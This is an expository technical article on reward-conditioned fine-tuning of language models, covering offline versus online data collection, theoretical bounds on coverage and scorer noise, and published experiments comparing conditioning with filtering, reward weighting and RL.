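# Offline and Iterative Online Data Collection in Reward-Conditioned Language Model Training

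## What is reward conditioning, and what makes its data offline or online?

Reward conditioning is a way of fine-tuning a language model on scored text. Researchers collect responses to a set of prompts, score each response, and put a short label for the score into the model's input. They then train the model, by the ordinary method for language models, to produce each response given its prompt and label. After training, the user puts the best label in front of a new prompt to get good text. The data are offline if all the scored responses are collected once, before training starts, and online if the model keeps supplying new ones as it trains.

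### Probability, reward and the reward token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it puts a probability on every token that could come next. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the example of a question about the capital of Australia: a well-trained model assigns Canberra the highest probability, but Melbourne, Sydney and Perth keep some too. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps,

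$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Supervised training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of this number for the responses in a dataset (maximum likelihood). Generation runs the same product forwards, drawing one token at a time. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (RL), a model used this way is a policy.

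A reward function $R(x, y)$ takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a number. It can be a classifier, such as Google's Perspective API, which *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used to score text from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic). It can also be a verifier, a program that checks a response against a known answer, as in the mathematics training of *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Both score only complete responses. As Lu and colleagues point out, a score for a full sample gives no token-by-token feedback, so researchers can't simply differentiate it to train the model toward higher scores.

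Reward conditioning gets round this by moving the score from the output side to the input side. Each scored response receives a label $r$ for its reward level, and a reward token carries that label in the input. The training objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled records and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is plain supervised learning. At test time the model samples from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_{\text{best}})$. The idea that makes bad data usable comes from Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, who observed that a mediocre attempt is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre score.

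Bayes' rule shows what the trained model should converge to. Write $\mu$ for the behaviour policy, meaning whatever model or people produced the responses. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network,

$$p(y \mid x, r) = \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(r \mid x, y)}{P(r \mid x)},$$

which is the single-response case of a formula that Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive for tasks with many steps. If the scoring rule is fixed, the numerator is 1 for responses that earn the label and 0 for the rest. Suppose a quarter of the behaviour policy's responses to some prompt earn the top label. Conditioning on that label makes each of them four times as likely and removes everything else. The relative odds among the good responses stay where they were, and a response that $\mu$ could never produce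 stays at zero. (A real network generalises between records, so it can do better or worse than this ideal.)

The average reward improves because we ask the model for the best label; the likelihood step does not raise it by itself. If labels are drawn at the frequencies they have in the data, the ideal model reproduces $\mu$ exactly. Kumar and colleagues' derivation likewise has one part that fits behaviour to each reward level and a separate part that shifts the requested level upwards.

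### One training record

In their toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues sorted responses into five equal groups by score. In an invented example of this method, the model continues the prompt "The new neighbours turned out to be" with "friendly, and they lent us a ladder", and the classifier returns 0.96. This continuation ranks 120th among 1,000 scored responses, so it falls in the top 200 and gets the label $r_5$. The training record is the token for $r_5$, then the prompt, then the response. The loss is computed only on the response tokens, since the label and the prompt serve as context.

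A second continuation of the same prompt, an insult, scores 0.20, ranks 950th and gets the label $r_1$. The model also trains on it, as an example of what follows $r_1$. After training, the user puts $r_5$ in front of every prompt.

These labels are relative, so "best" means best among the responses collected so far. The ladder sentence would drop to $r_4$ in a pool of kinder text. When a verifier checks the responses, ranking is unnecessary and two labels, correct and incorrect, are enough.

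### Where the method came from

Control codes for text came first. In September 2019, Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce released a model trained on text prefixed with codes for domain, style or task. Some of these codes served as scores: "Rating: 5.0" produced a happy review of a hair product, and "Rating: 1.0" a complaint about a flimsy case. That December, Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed agents that take a desired reward and a time limit as a command and learn from their own past which actions fulfil it. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) developed a working algorithm from this proposal in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, and Kumar and colleagues independently arrived at much the same method. Both algorithms controlled agents in games and simulated physics, and both were online: the agent trained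 on its past episodes, acted under more ambitious commands, and added the results to its data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, instead trained a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, only on fixed logs of play. Because this method collects no new data, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as essentially one iteration of the upside-down procedure. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits upside-down RL with most of its success in the offline setting. In 2022, Lu and colleagues applied the idea to language models and restored the online loop, citing the Decision Transformer and control codes among their sources. A descendant, *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), uses an offline stage followed by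 online rounds, and conditions on written feedback instead of a score.

### Three distinctions

Researchers often run three properties of these methods together, although each can vary without the others.

Whether data is **offline or online** depends on when collection stops. Chen and colleagues define the offline setting as learning from a fixed, limited dataset of episodes from arbitrary policies, with no chance to explore or collect more feedback. In an online run, collection and training alternate. The language-model literature uses these terms loosely. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) classes it as offline RL when a model generates responses, a filter selects some and the model trains on them, even though the cycle can repeat. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also classes ReST, an iterated method,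 as offline RL. For comparing what the data can contain, it is more useful to group methods by whether the current model ever refreshes the data. Under that grouping, both methods become online as soon as the cycle repeats.

Online methods also vary in how often they alternate between collecting data and training. The verbal-feedback method becomes semi-online rather than fully online as the number of gradient steps between rounds increases. Schmidhuber thought the right interval depended on how much time and compute acting and training require. A robot could retrain after every movement if each one takes longer than billions of training iterations, while an agent in a simulator that needs little compute can go a long time between updates.

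Data are **on-policy** if the current model produced the responses, and **off-policy** if an older version, another model or a person did. An online method can train almost entirely on off-policy data. Kumar and colleagues collected 2,000 new steps per iteration into a buffer that held 100,000, so a full buffer reached back 50 iterations and only 2% of it came from the latest policy. Lu and colleagues call Quark "online, off-policy" because its data pool (the store of prompts, responses and scores) keeps samples from earlier rounds. If a model instead writes its own fixed dataset, the data are on-policy at the first gradient step and drift off-policy as the parameters change. Reward conditioning tolerates stale data fairly well because a record that a response earned a certain score stays true whoever wrote the response. However, the mixture of responses behind each reward label still depends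 on which models or people wrote them.

**Reward conditioning** trains on low-scoring data as well as high-scoring data, while **filtering** discards the low-scoring data. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on control tasks by training an imitator, with no return label, on only the top-scoring part of each dataset. They found no real difference where data were plentiful. Imitating the best 10% averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, on a scale where 100 is expert level. On Atari games with 1% of the available logs, filtering did far worse. It scored 28.5 against 267.5 in Breakout and 2.5 against 106.1 in Pong, where 100 is a professional player. The Breakout figure varied a lot over its three seeds, and in a third game, Qbert, imitating all the data slightly beat conditioning. Still, the pattern makes sense, because poor episodes carry information about how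 the game works, and that information is more useful when data are scarce.

A method can also combine filtering and conditioning. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best episodes in their buffer and conditioned on return, accepting that the trained agent might not reliably produce low returns when given commands for them.

### The methods it competes with

Many of these methods share one component, the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model $p_\theta$ close to a reference model $p_0$, usually the model before tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

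$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{v} p_0(v) \log \frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)},$$

summed over the possible next tokens $v$, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. A coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight in the objective. Lu and colleagues compute this quantity exactly at every token. The RL methods they compare against instead subtract $\beta \log (p_\theta / p_0)$ from the reward of each sampled response, which on average measures the divergence in the other direction. Quark's version therefore penalises the model most for abandoning text that the original would have written, and the RL version for writing text to which the original gave little probability. Some recent work on reasoning leaves the penalty out altogether. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration.

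Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the older standard for on-policy RL. At each iteration it collects fresh data with the current policy, a step that *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out in pseudocode. It then estimates an advantage $A$ for each action (for a language model, each token), which is how much better things went than expected. The expectation comes from a value function, a learned predictor of future reward, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. PPO maximises the average of

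$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, say, a good token earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. That removes the incentive to move far on the strength of one batch.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, keeps the clipping but drops the value function. The model samples a group of responses to the same question, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the mean is 0.25, the correct responses get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about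 −0.6. Training therefore lowers the probability of the wrong responses, whereas reward conditioning raises their probability given a low-reward label. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* trains only on groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect response.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest of the three. The model samples responses, a reward function or verifier scores them, and supervised training continues on those that passed, with no reward token. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the equivalent for robots, which keeps the top k% of demonstrations by return. For any one prompt, and with unlimited data, the method has the same target distribution as reward conditioning with the best label, which is the behaviour policy restricted to its successes. Any advantage for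 the reward token must therefore come from what a finite network learns from the failures. Like reward conditioning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning can run once on a fixed set or in repeated rounds.

PPO and GRPO require fresh samples during training, but for reward conditioning, repeated data collection is optional. Kumar and colleagues, who introduced reward conditioning, named exploration as a likely weak point because their procedure relied on generalisation and chance to find anything better than what was already in the buffer. What does a reward-conditioned language model gain from repeatedly collecting its own data that it could not get from one fixed dataset? When does the repeated procedure amount to reinforcement learning?

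## What can a model learn from a fixed set of scored responses?

As the Bayes formula above showed, training on a fixed dataset ideally produces a reweighted copy of the behaviour policy. A real network only approximates this copy, and how closely it does so depends mostly on how common good responses are in the data. The usefulness of the result also depends on how much chance affects the scores.

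### The ideal result

Two random steps produce each training record. The behaviour policy writes response $y$ with probability $\mu(y \mid x)$, and the scorer then gives it label $r$ with probability $P(r \mid x, y)$. The pair therefore has probability $\mu(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y)$. Adding this up over all responses gives the overall frequency of the label for that prompt, $P(r \mid x)$. Dividing by that frequency gives the distribution of responses among the records that carry the label:

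$$p(y \mid x, r) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y')}.$$

Maximum-likelihood training heads for this distribution because, for each label, the average log-likelihood equals a constant minus the KL divergence from $p(\cdot \mid x, r)$ to the model. That divergence is zero only when the two match. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* derives the same result for written feedback, with the restriction that the match holds only for feedback that can occur in the data. The paper also shows that the ideal distribution solves

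$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log P(r \mid x, y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

The first term favours responses likely to earn the label, and the second penalises departures from the behaviour policy. Researchers choose the weight of this KL penalty in PPO-style training, but with conditioning it is always 1.

A language model has to commit to each token before any score exists. Applying Bayes' rule one token at a time gives

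$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, r) = \mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{P(r \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(r \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The fraction is the chance of earning the label after the token divided by the chance before it, assuming that the behaviour policy writes the rest. For example, if a quarter of the continuations of a half-written proof are correct, but half of those that start with "Suppose" are, then conditioning on "correct" doubles the probability of "Suppose". The training records don't include these chances, so the network has to learn them from many labelled examples.

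Both formulas multiply $\mu$, so a response with zero probability under $\mu$ keeps zero probability. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a response with probability one in a billion will almost certainly be missing from a dataset of 100,000 samples. Conditioning can also multiply a response's probability by at most $1/P(r \mid x)$, because $P(r \mid x, y)$ is at most 1.

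### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response, A, B and C, and users approve each kind with a fixed probability. The behaviour policy produces A nine times out of ten and C once in a thousand.

| Response | Probability before | Chance of approval | Probability of being written and approved | Probability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.1 | 0.0900 | 0.641 |
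| B | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.0495 | 0.352 |
| C | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.0010 | 0.007 |

The fourth column sums to 0.1405, the approval rate of the behaviour policy. Dividing each entry by 0.1405 gives the last column. The new approval rate is $0.641 \times 0.1 + 0.352 \times 0.5 + 0.007 \times 1.0$, or about 0.25.

Most of the gain comes from B, which was already fairly common and is five times as good as A. C gained by the largest factor that the ceiling allows, about seven, and the model still writes it less than 1% of the time. A remains the most likely response. Someone who knew the three approval chances would always answer C and get an approval rate of 1. (A second round of sampling would start from the probabilities in the last column, but that is no longer offline training.)

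The example assumes that the same response can be approved one time and rejected another. If the scorer always gave the same text the same verdict, the ideal model would drop all the failing texts and succeed every time after a single round. Trained models fall short of this because they would have to identify a wrong step before writing it. A network that can identify a promising approach, but can't carry it out more reliably, behaves much like the table. It chooses better among A, B and C, but the chance of success within each stays the same.

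### How far one round can move the model

Success conditioning is reward conditioning with a yes-or-no reward. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an exact formula for its gain. For a single choice among responses, write $q(y)$ for the chance that response $y$ succeeds. The relative improvement in the success rate is then

$$\frac{\text{new rate} - \text{old rate}}{\text{old rate}} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } q}{\text{mean of } q}\right)^2,$$

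with both statistics taken over responses from the behaviour policy. In the A/B/C example the mean is 0.1405 and the standard deviation about 0.1225, so the formula gives an improvement of 76%, which matches the rise from 0.14 to 0.25. A square can't be negative, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. For choices made over several steps, the right-hand side at each step is a lower limit on the improvement from there.

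The formula also shows when a round achieves very little. Russo considers two actions that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505, under a behaviour policy that picks each half the time. Conditioning on success shifts the choice to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005 and closes 1% of the gap to the better action. With enough data, a method that estimated the two success rates could pick the better action every time. To gauge how much a round has gained without new samples or scores, Russo suggests measuring the distance between the old and new models on the successful training responses.

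Success conditioning gives the largest first-order improvement within a limit on the $\chi^2$ divergence, $\sum_y \mu(y)\left(\pi(y)/\mu(y) - 1\right)^2$. Under a fixed $\chi^2$ limit, a response of probability $\delta$ can rise only to the order of $\sqrt{\delta}$, while a fixed limit on the KL divergence used in RL penalties allows the order of $1/\log(1/\delta)$. Ignoring constants, a one-in-a-million response could rise to 0.1% under the $\chi^2$ limit and 7% under the KL limit. A method that maximises reward under a KL limit can therefore raise the probability of a rare good response much further in one step, if the response is known to be good.

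### When the requested reward arrives

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for tasks with $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Write $s_1$ for the starting state, $f(s_1)$ for the total reward that the user requests, and $J$ for the average total that the conditioned policy earns. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy attains the requested total with probability at least $\alpha$.
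- **Near determinism.** At each step, the reward and the next state are fixed functions of the current state and action, except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** After each step, the requested total falls by the reward just received.

Under these assumptions, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

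If nothing is random ($\epsilon = 0$) and the behaviour policy sometimes attains the requested total, the right-hand side is zero, so there is no shortfall. Requesting the best attainable total then gives an optimal policy. With a little randomness, the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which the shortfall is that large, up to constant factors.

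Most of this simplifies for a language model that answers a prompt in one turn. Appending a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the next state is deterministic. The score arrives only at the end, so the label stays the same throughout and consistency holds automatically. Prompts can vary at random because the theorem allows random starting states. We can also treat the whole response as one action, which sets $H$ to 1. This leaves $\alpha$, the probability that the behaviour policy produces a response with the given label on this prompt, and $\epsilon$, the noise in the scorer.

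For a pass-or-fail score, a short calculation gives a sharper version of the bound. Suppose the scorer departs from its usual verdict on any given response with probability at most $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is no more than a half. The conditioned model writes $y$ with probability $\mu(y \mid x)P(1 \mid x, y)/\alpha$, and a fresh scoring then fails it with probability $P(0 \mid x, y)$. The product $P(1 \mid x, y)P(0 \mid x, y)$ is at most $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, so

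$$\text{failure rate} \le \frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{\alpha}.$$

With 1% scorer noise and a behaviour policy that passes 20% of the time, the conditioned model fails at most 5% of the time. If the behaviour policy passes only 1% of the time, the upper bound on the conditioned model's failure rate rises to 99%, which is almost no guarantee. Scorer noise that has little effect on easy prompts can therefore cause frequent failures on hard ones.

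The coverage assumption applies to each prompt separately, so an average over prompts can hide cases where it fails. Lu and colleagues give the top label to the best fifth of a whole pool of responses, which makes average coverage 20% by construction. A particular prompt might still have no top-label responses, and the model's behaviour on it would then depend entirely on what it generalises from other prompts.

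### Luck and skill

Conditioning treats a response that got its label by luck the same as one that gets it every time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues isolate this problem in three small examples, shown here with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

In the simplest case, the only action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A user can condition on a reward of 1, but the policy's average reward is still 0.1. No better action was available, so the only harm is that the user wrongly expects a reward of 1.

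The next example adds an alternative that always gives a reward of 0.9, and the behaviour policy picks each action half the time. Every record with a reward of 1 comes from the gamble, so a model conditioned on 1 always gambles and averages 0.1 instead of 0.9. Something similar could happen with text if a plain answer always got four stars and a provocative one got five stars from a tenth of raters and one star from the rest. A model conditioned on five stars would produce only the provocative answer. In both cases, conditioning on a slightly lower reward (0.9, or four stars) solves the problem.

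In the last example, no choice of label helps. A good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. A bad action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and the behaviour policy takes it 90% of the time. Successes from each action make up 9% of all records, so a model conditioned on success picks the two actions equally often. Its success rate is 0.5, which is clearly better than the behaviour policy's 0.18, as expected from Russo's result, but well below the 0.9 it would reach by always taking the good action.

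Noisy verifiers create the same difficulty for reasoning tasks. Suppose a verifier misjudges a random 1% of answers, whether right or wrong. If the behaviour policy solves a problem 20% of the time, 96% of the accepted answers are right. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, only 9% are right, and a model that imitated the accepted answers exactly would usually be wrong. Systematic mistakes have a different effect. If a classifier always overrates a certain phrase, high scores don't depend on luck, so a model conditioned on high scores reliably achieves them, but with the wrong text.

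*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data doesn't stop a reward-conditioned model from copying actions that were only lucky. In its gambling task, one action always pays 1 and two others pay random amounts. The behaviour policy takes each a third of the time. Among records with a reward of 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. Conditioning on a reward of 1 therefore earns an average of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2.5 \approx -0.17$, even with infinite data. A Decision Transformer trained on the task got −0.02 at best, averaged over three seeds, although the safe action always pays 1.

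One remedy is to label each episode with the mean return of a group of episodes instead of its own return. A network forms the groups so that they carry no information about chance events. This version reached 1.0 on the gambling task. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that the method doesn't account for randomness in the reward itself, and that it gives two very different behaviours the same label if their average returns are equal.

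For single-turn text, a simpler option is to score each response several times and use the mean as its label. In the A/B/C example, with enough ratings, only C would get a label of 1.0. A model conditioned on 1.0 would then always write C, compared with 0.7% of the time under single ratings. Averaging removes the noise from the bound, but it gives the model few examples of the best label to learn from, because only one record in a thousand would have that label, compared with 140 in a thousand labeled "approved" under single ratings.

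The choice of cut-off also matters when scores are continuous. Russo considers 100 actions under a behaviour policy that picks each equally often. One is reliable, with scores clustered around 0.9, and the other 99 are volatile, with scores that average 0.5 but tend to land near 0 or 1. With a fairly high cut-off for "success", conditioning improves the average score more than it would if each record counted as a success with probability equal to its score, but with a very high cut-off it lowers the average. For example, the scores of a typical volatile action might follow a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.8, the reliable action passes 92% of the time and the volatile one 30%. At 0.99, they pass 1.5% and 6.4% of the time, so conditioning favours the volatile action. Conditioning is therefore guaranteed to do no harm only when performance is measured by the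 success criterion that defines the label.

### Limited data

So far the model has matched the ideal distribution exactly. With finite data it has some average error $L$, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues measure as the KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the model, averaged over all states and labels in the data. They bound the cost of this error by

$$J_{\text{ideal}} - J_{\text{trained}} \le \frac{C}{\alpha}H^2\sqrt{2L},$$

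where $C$ limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the behaviour policy did. If a whole response counts as one action, the only states are prompts, which arrive at the same rate whichever model answers them, so $C$ is 1. Return coverage is again in the denominator because $L$ averages over every label. If the best label marks 1% of the records, a model can be badly wrong about that label while its average error stays small. The part of the bound that depends on the number of records $N$ shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving the coverage takes 16 times as much data to keep the same guarantee. This is a worst case, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues leave open whether the rate in $N$ is the best possible.

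Russo measures the error only on successful responses and obtains a bound without $\alpha$. For text generation, the trained model's success rate differs from the ideal by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess log-loss per response, summed over its tokens. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points, $\Delta$ must be 0.02 or less, which is demanding for a response of several hundred tokens. Coverage still matters because it determines how many successful responses the model can learn from.

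Brandfonbrener and colleagues find bounds of nearly the same form for imitating the top few per cent of responses. Imitation has fewer records to learn from, but the conditioned model has to learn a separate behaviour for every label, which may require a larger network. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect conditioning to do better when low-scoring records still contain useful information about the task, as was the case in the Atari experiments with scarce data. A pretrained language model already knows a lot of what failed responses could teach it about writing, so it may well benefit less from them.

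Data can be varied and still have poor return coverage. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), on offline RL theory, defines coverage by the ratio of how often a target policy would take an action in a state to how often the data contain that action in that state. A more random behaviour policy tends to improve this action coverage because it tries more actions, but it also makes complete high-scoring episodes rarer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows the effect on a 20-step task, where return-conditioned models matched plain imitation when the behaviour policy was 5% or 30% random, but dropped to 86% of the optimal value when it was 90% random. Action coverage and return coverage are much closer in single-turn text because the response is a single action, so a dataset that covers a good response also contains its score.

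### Reward levels that the data do not contain

If no record carries the requested label, $P(r \mid x)$ is zero and the formula for the ideal distribution becomes zero divided by zero. Training then does not directly constrain the model's output for that label, which depends instead on how the network generalises.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared two models on simulated robots at different target returns. The models were the Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler network that takes the current state and the target return as one combined input. RvS's performance followed the target up to roughly the best return in the data. With higher targets, its performance depended on data quality. On a walking task, it held steady with two better datasets but dropped sharply with a third that consisted mostly of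 poor episodes. The Decision Transformer's performance held steady with all three.

A model whose performance holds steady when the target is above its training range isn't delivering the higher reward. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer ignored such targets, which it could do because state and target were separate tokens. After they merged the two into one token, performance fell quickly when the target was too high. A reward token in a language model is also separate from the rest of the input, so a similar tolerance seems plausible there, though these experiments don't test it.

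They also trained models directly to tolerate excessive targets, aiming to keep them near the best behaviour in the data. Their method takes high-return episodes, raises the target above any return in the data, and trains the network to produce the same actions. It also samples high-return episodes more often. Average performance rose by 18% for RvS and 8% for the Decision Transformer.

Raising the target reward can worsen a model's output even when the target is below the theoretical maximum. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) used a reward-conditioned model to generate movements for a simulated hopping robot, where the highest possible total reward was 400. Targets above 320 lowered the reward the robot obtained. The paper also conditions an image generator on a target reward, and higher targets gave more colourful and vivid images of lower quality.

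The case for extrapolation is stronger in language models, where labels can have meanings of their own. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) put an instruction such as "generate responses of score 9" in the prompt and ask for a score of 10 after training. They train on pairs of responses with a preference loss instead of plain maximum likelihood. The preferred response in each pair is the one whose score the prompt names, even if it is the worse of the two. In their toy example, one response scores 9 and the other 8, and they argue that a model that learns what separates the two can generalise towards 10. However, their formal guarantee includes a coverage term, so it doesn't show that a model can reach a level of quality absent from the data.

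*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* makes a similar argument about words. A dataset may contain responses described as correct but long-winded and others described as concise but wrong, with hardly any that are both correct and concise. A model that understands these descriptions might combine them, much as image generators can draw a banana surfing although few training pictures show one. This would work only if the label uses words or numbers the model already understands. A new special token that never appears in the training data has no learned meaning to extrapolate from. Lu and colleagues use special tokens but avoid this problem by assigning them by rank, so some response in the pool always has the best one.

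## How well have reward-conditioned language models done on fixed data?

In experiments from 2023, reward conditioning on fixed data mostly beat filtering and reward weighting, and in one comparison it matched PPO with about a tenth of the compute. However, people or other models had written most of the training text, and much of it was already good. So these experiments tested how well a reward token picks out the good part of a mixed dataset more than how far a model can improve on its own responses.

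### Labels in pretraining text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used reward tokens from the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Their model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, or from Python files on GitHub. A program scored every sentence, or every line of code, on one of three tasks:

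- **Toxicity:** the probability, according to a classifier, that the sentence is toxic.
- **Personal information:** the number of names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character.
- **Code style:** the number of violations of PEP8, the Python style guide, per character.

The researchers compared each segment's score with a threshold and put one of two special tokens, "good" or "bad", in front of the segment. For personal information and code style the threshold was zero, so a single violation made a segment bad. For toxicity, a sentence was bad if its estimated probability of being toxic exceeded about 0.00056. Labelling each segment worked substantially better than putting one label on a whole document. To generate text, the researchers started with the good token and blocked the model from producing the bad one.

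Over 4,096 samples, a model with ordinary pretraining had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and the conditioned model averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The sentences labeled good all scored 0.00056 or less, so a model that reproduced them exactly would do better still. Part of the remaining gap may come from the test, because the classifier scored whole samples instead of single sentences, and only the first sentence of each sample directly followed a label. The researchers had blocked both label tokens after the start.

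The ordinary model's low score also indicates that most of the corpus was harmless. Conditioning had to suppress an uncommon harmful behaviour that was clearly labelled in the data, which is much easier than finding an uncommon good behaviour.

### Filtering and weighting on the same text

Korbak and colleagues ran several other methods on the same corpora. Their filtering method dropped every document whose average score fell below a threshold, then repeated the remaining documents until the model had seen the same number of tokens. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) kept all the text but multiplied the log-likelihood of each segment by

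$$\exp(R/\beta),$$

where $R$ is the segment's reward (here, minus its toxicity or its rate of violations) and a smaller $\beta$ makes the differences in weight larger.

They judged each model by its average score and by its KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model whose output served as a rough standard of general ability. Conditioning was the only method that no other method beat on both measures in any of the three tasks. Filtering had the best or second-best score on every task and scored better than conditioning on code style, but it lost more general ability than any other method on personal information and code style. RWR improved the scores only slightly.

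Conditioning differs from filtering in two ways in this comparison. It keeps low-scoring text, and it labels individual sentences, while filtering discards whole documents based on their average score. Filtering that skipped the loss only on low-scoring sentences and kept the rest of the document would separate the two effects.

RWR's weak results are less surprising given its weights. In the toxicity runs $\beta$ was 1, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still got 37% of the weight of a clean one. For personal information $\beta$ was 10. A 100-character sentence with one email address has a reward of −0.01 and so a weight of 0.999, which makes the objective almost the same as in ordinary pretraining. Korbak and colleagues had tuned $\beta$, but RWR hardly used the reward at the values they chose.

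Conditioning only slightly reduced general ability on most language tasks. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the toxicity-conditioned model averaged 71.4, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model and 58.2 for RWR. Code was an exception. On HumanEval, which tests whether models can write short programs that pass test cases, filtering and RWR matched or beat conditioning. With 100 attempts per problem, only filtering matched ordinary pretraining.

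### Starting the labels late

Most developers add feedback after pretraining, so Korbak and colleagues also tried conditioning as fine-tuning. They switched the ordinary model to labelled text after 50% or 90% of its training, which left about 1.66 billion tokens in the first case and 300 million in the second. All the runs used the same text in the same order.

On every task, the models that began training with labels partway through ended with worse scores than the model that had seen labels throughout. The fully conditioned model produced 1.3 items of personal information per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 for the model switched halfway through training and 2.3 for the one switched at 90%. Even the shorter fine-tuning run made up 10% of all training, while instruction tuning at the time typically used between 0.2% and 1.6% of the pretraining budget.

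Korbak and colleagues conclude that models should learn good behaviour from the outset instead of learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. Their results fit that view, but the model that started early was also trained on two to eleven times as much labelled text. The models that started late were also at a disadvantage because adding two unfamiliar tokens to a trained model worsened its output for roughly the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run.

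They also tried RL with a KL penalty, but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. The study therefore does not show how conditioning compares with well-tuned RL.

### When the context outweighs the label

A model given a good token at the start of its input can still be influenced by the rest of the input. Korbak and colleagues tested this by having another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output. They ran ten rounds, building on the most successful prompts as they went. By the end, the conditioned model's score for bad output was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's on toxicity and personal information, but it had kept rising with no clear plateau. Early labelling helped here too. On personal information, the fully conditioned model took ten rounds to get as bad as the fine-tuned model was after one.

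Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why context has this power. If $f$ is some attribute of the text to come, an ordinary model that has read the context $c$ predicts the next token $w$ by averaging over the values that $f$ might have,

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_f P(f \mid c)\,P(w \mid f, c),$$

and whoever writes the context controls the weights $P(f \mid c)$. A model that receives $f$ directly doesn't need to guess it, provided that it has learned to rely on the label. The incentive to do so is the mutual information between the label and the text, given the context, which is the amount by which reading the label can lower the training loss.

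This incentive is small when there are only two labels. A good-or-bad label can save at most one bit per segment, or 0.29 bits if 95% of segments are good. The saving is close to zero if the context already makes the label obvious.

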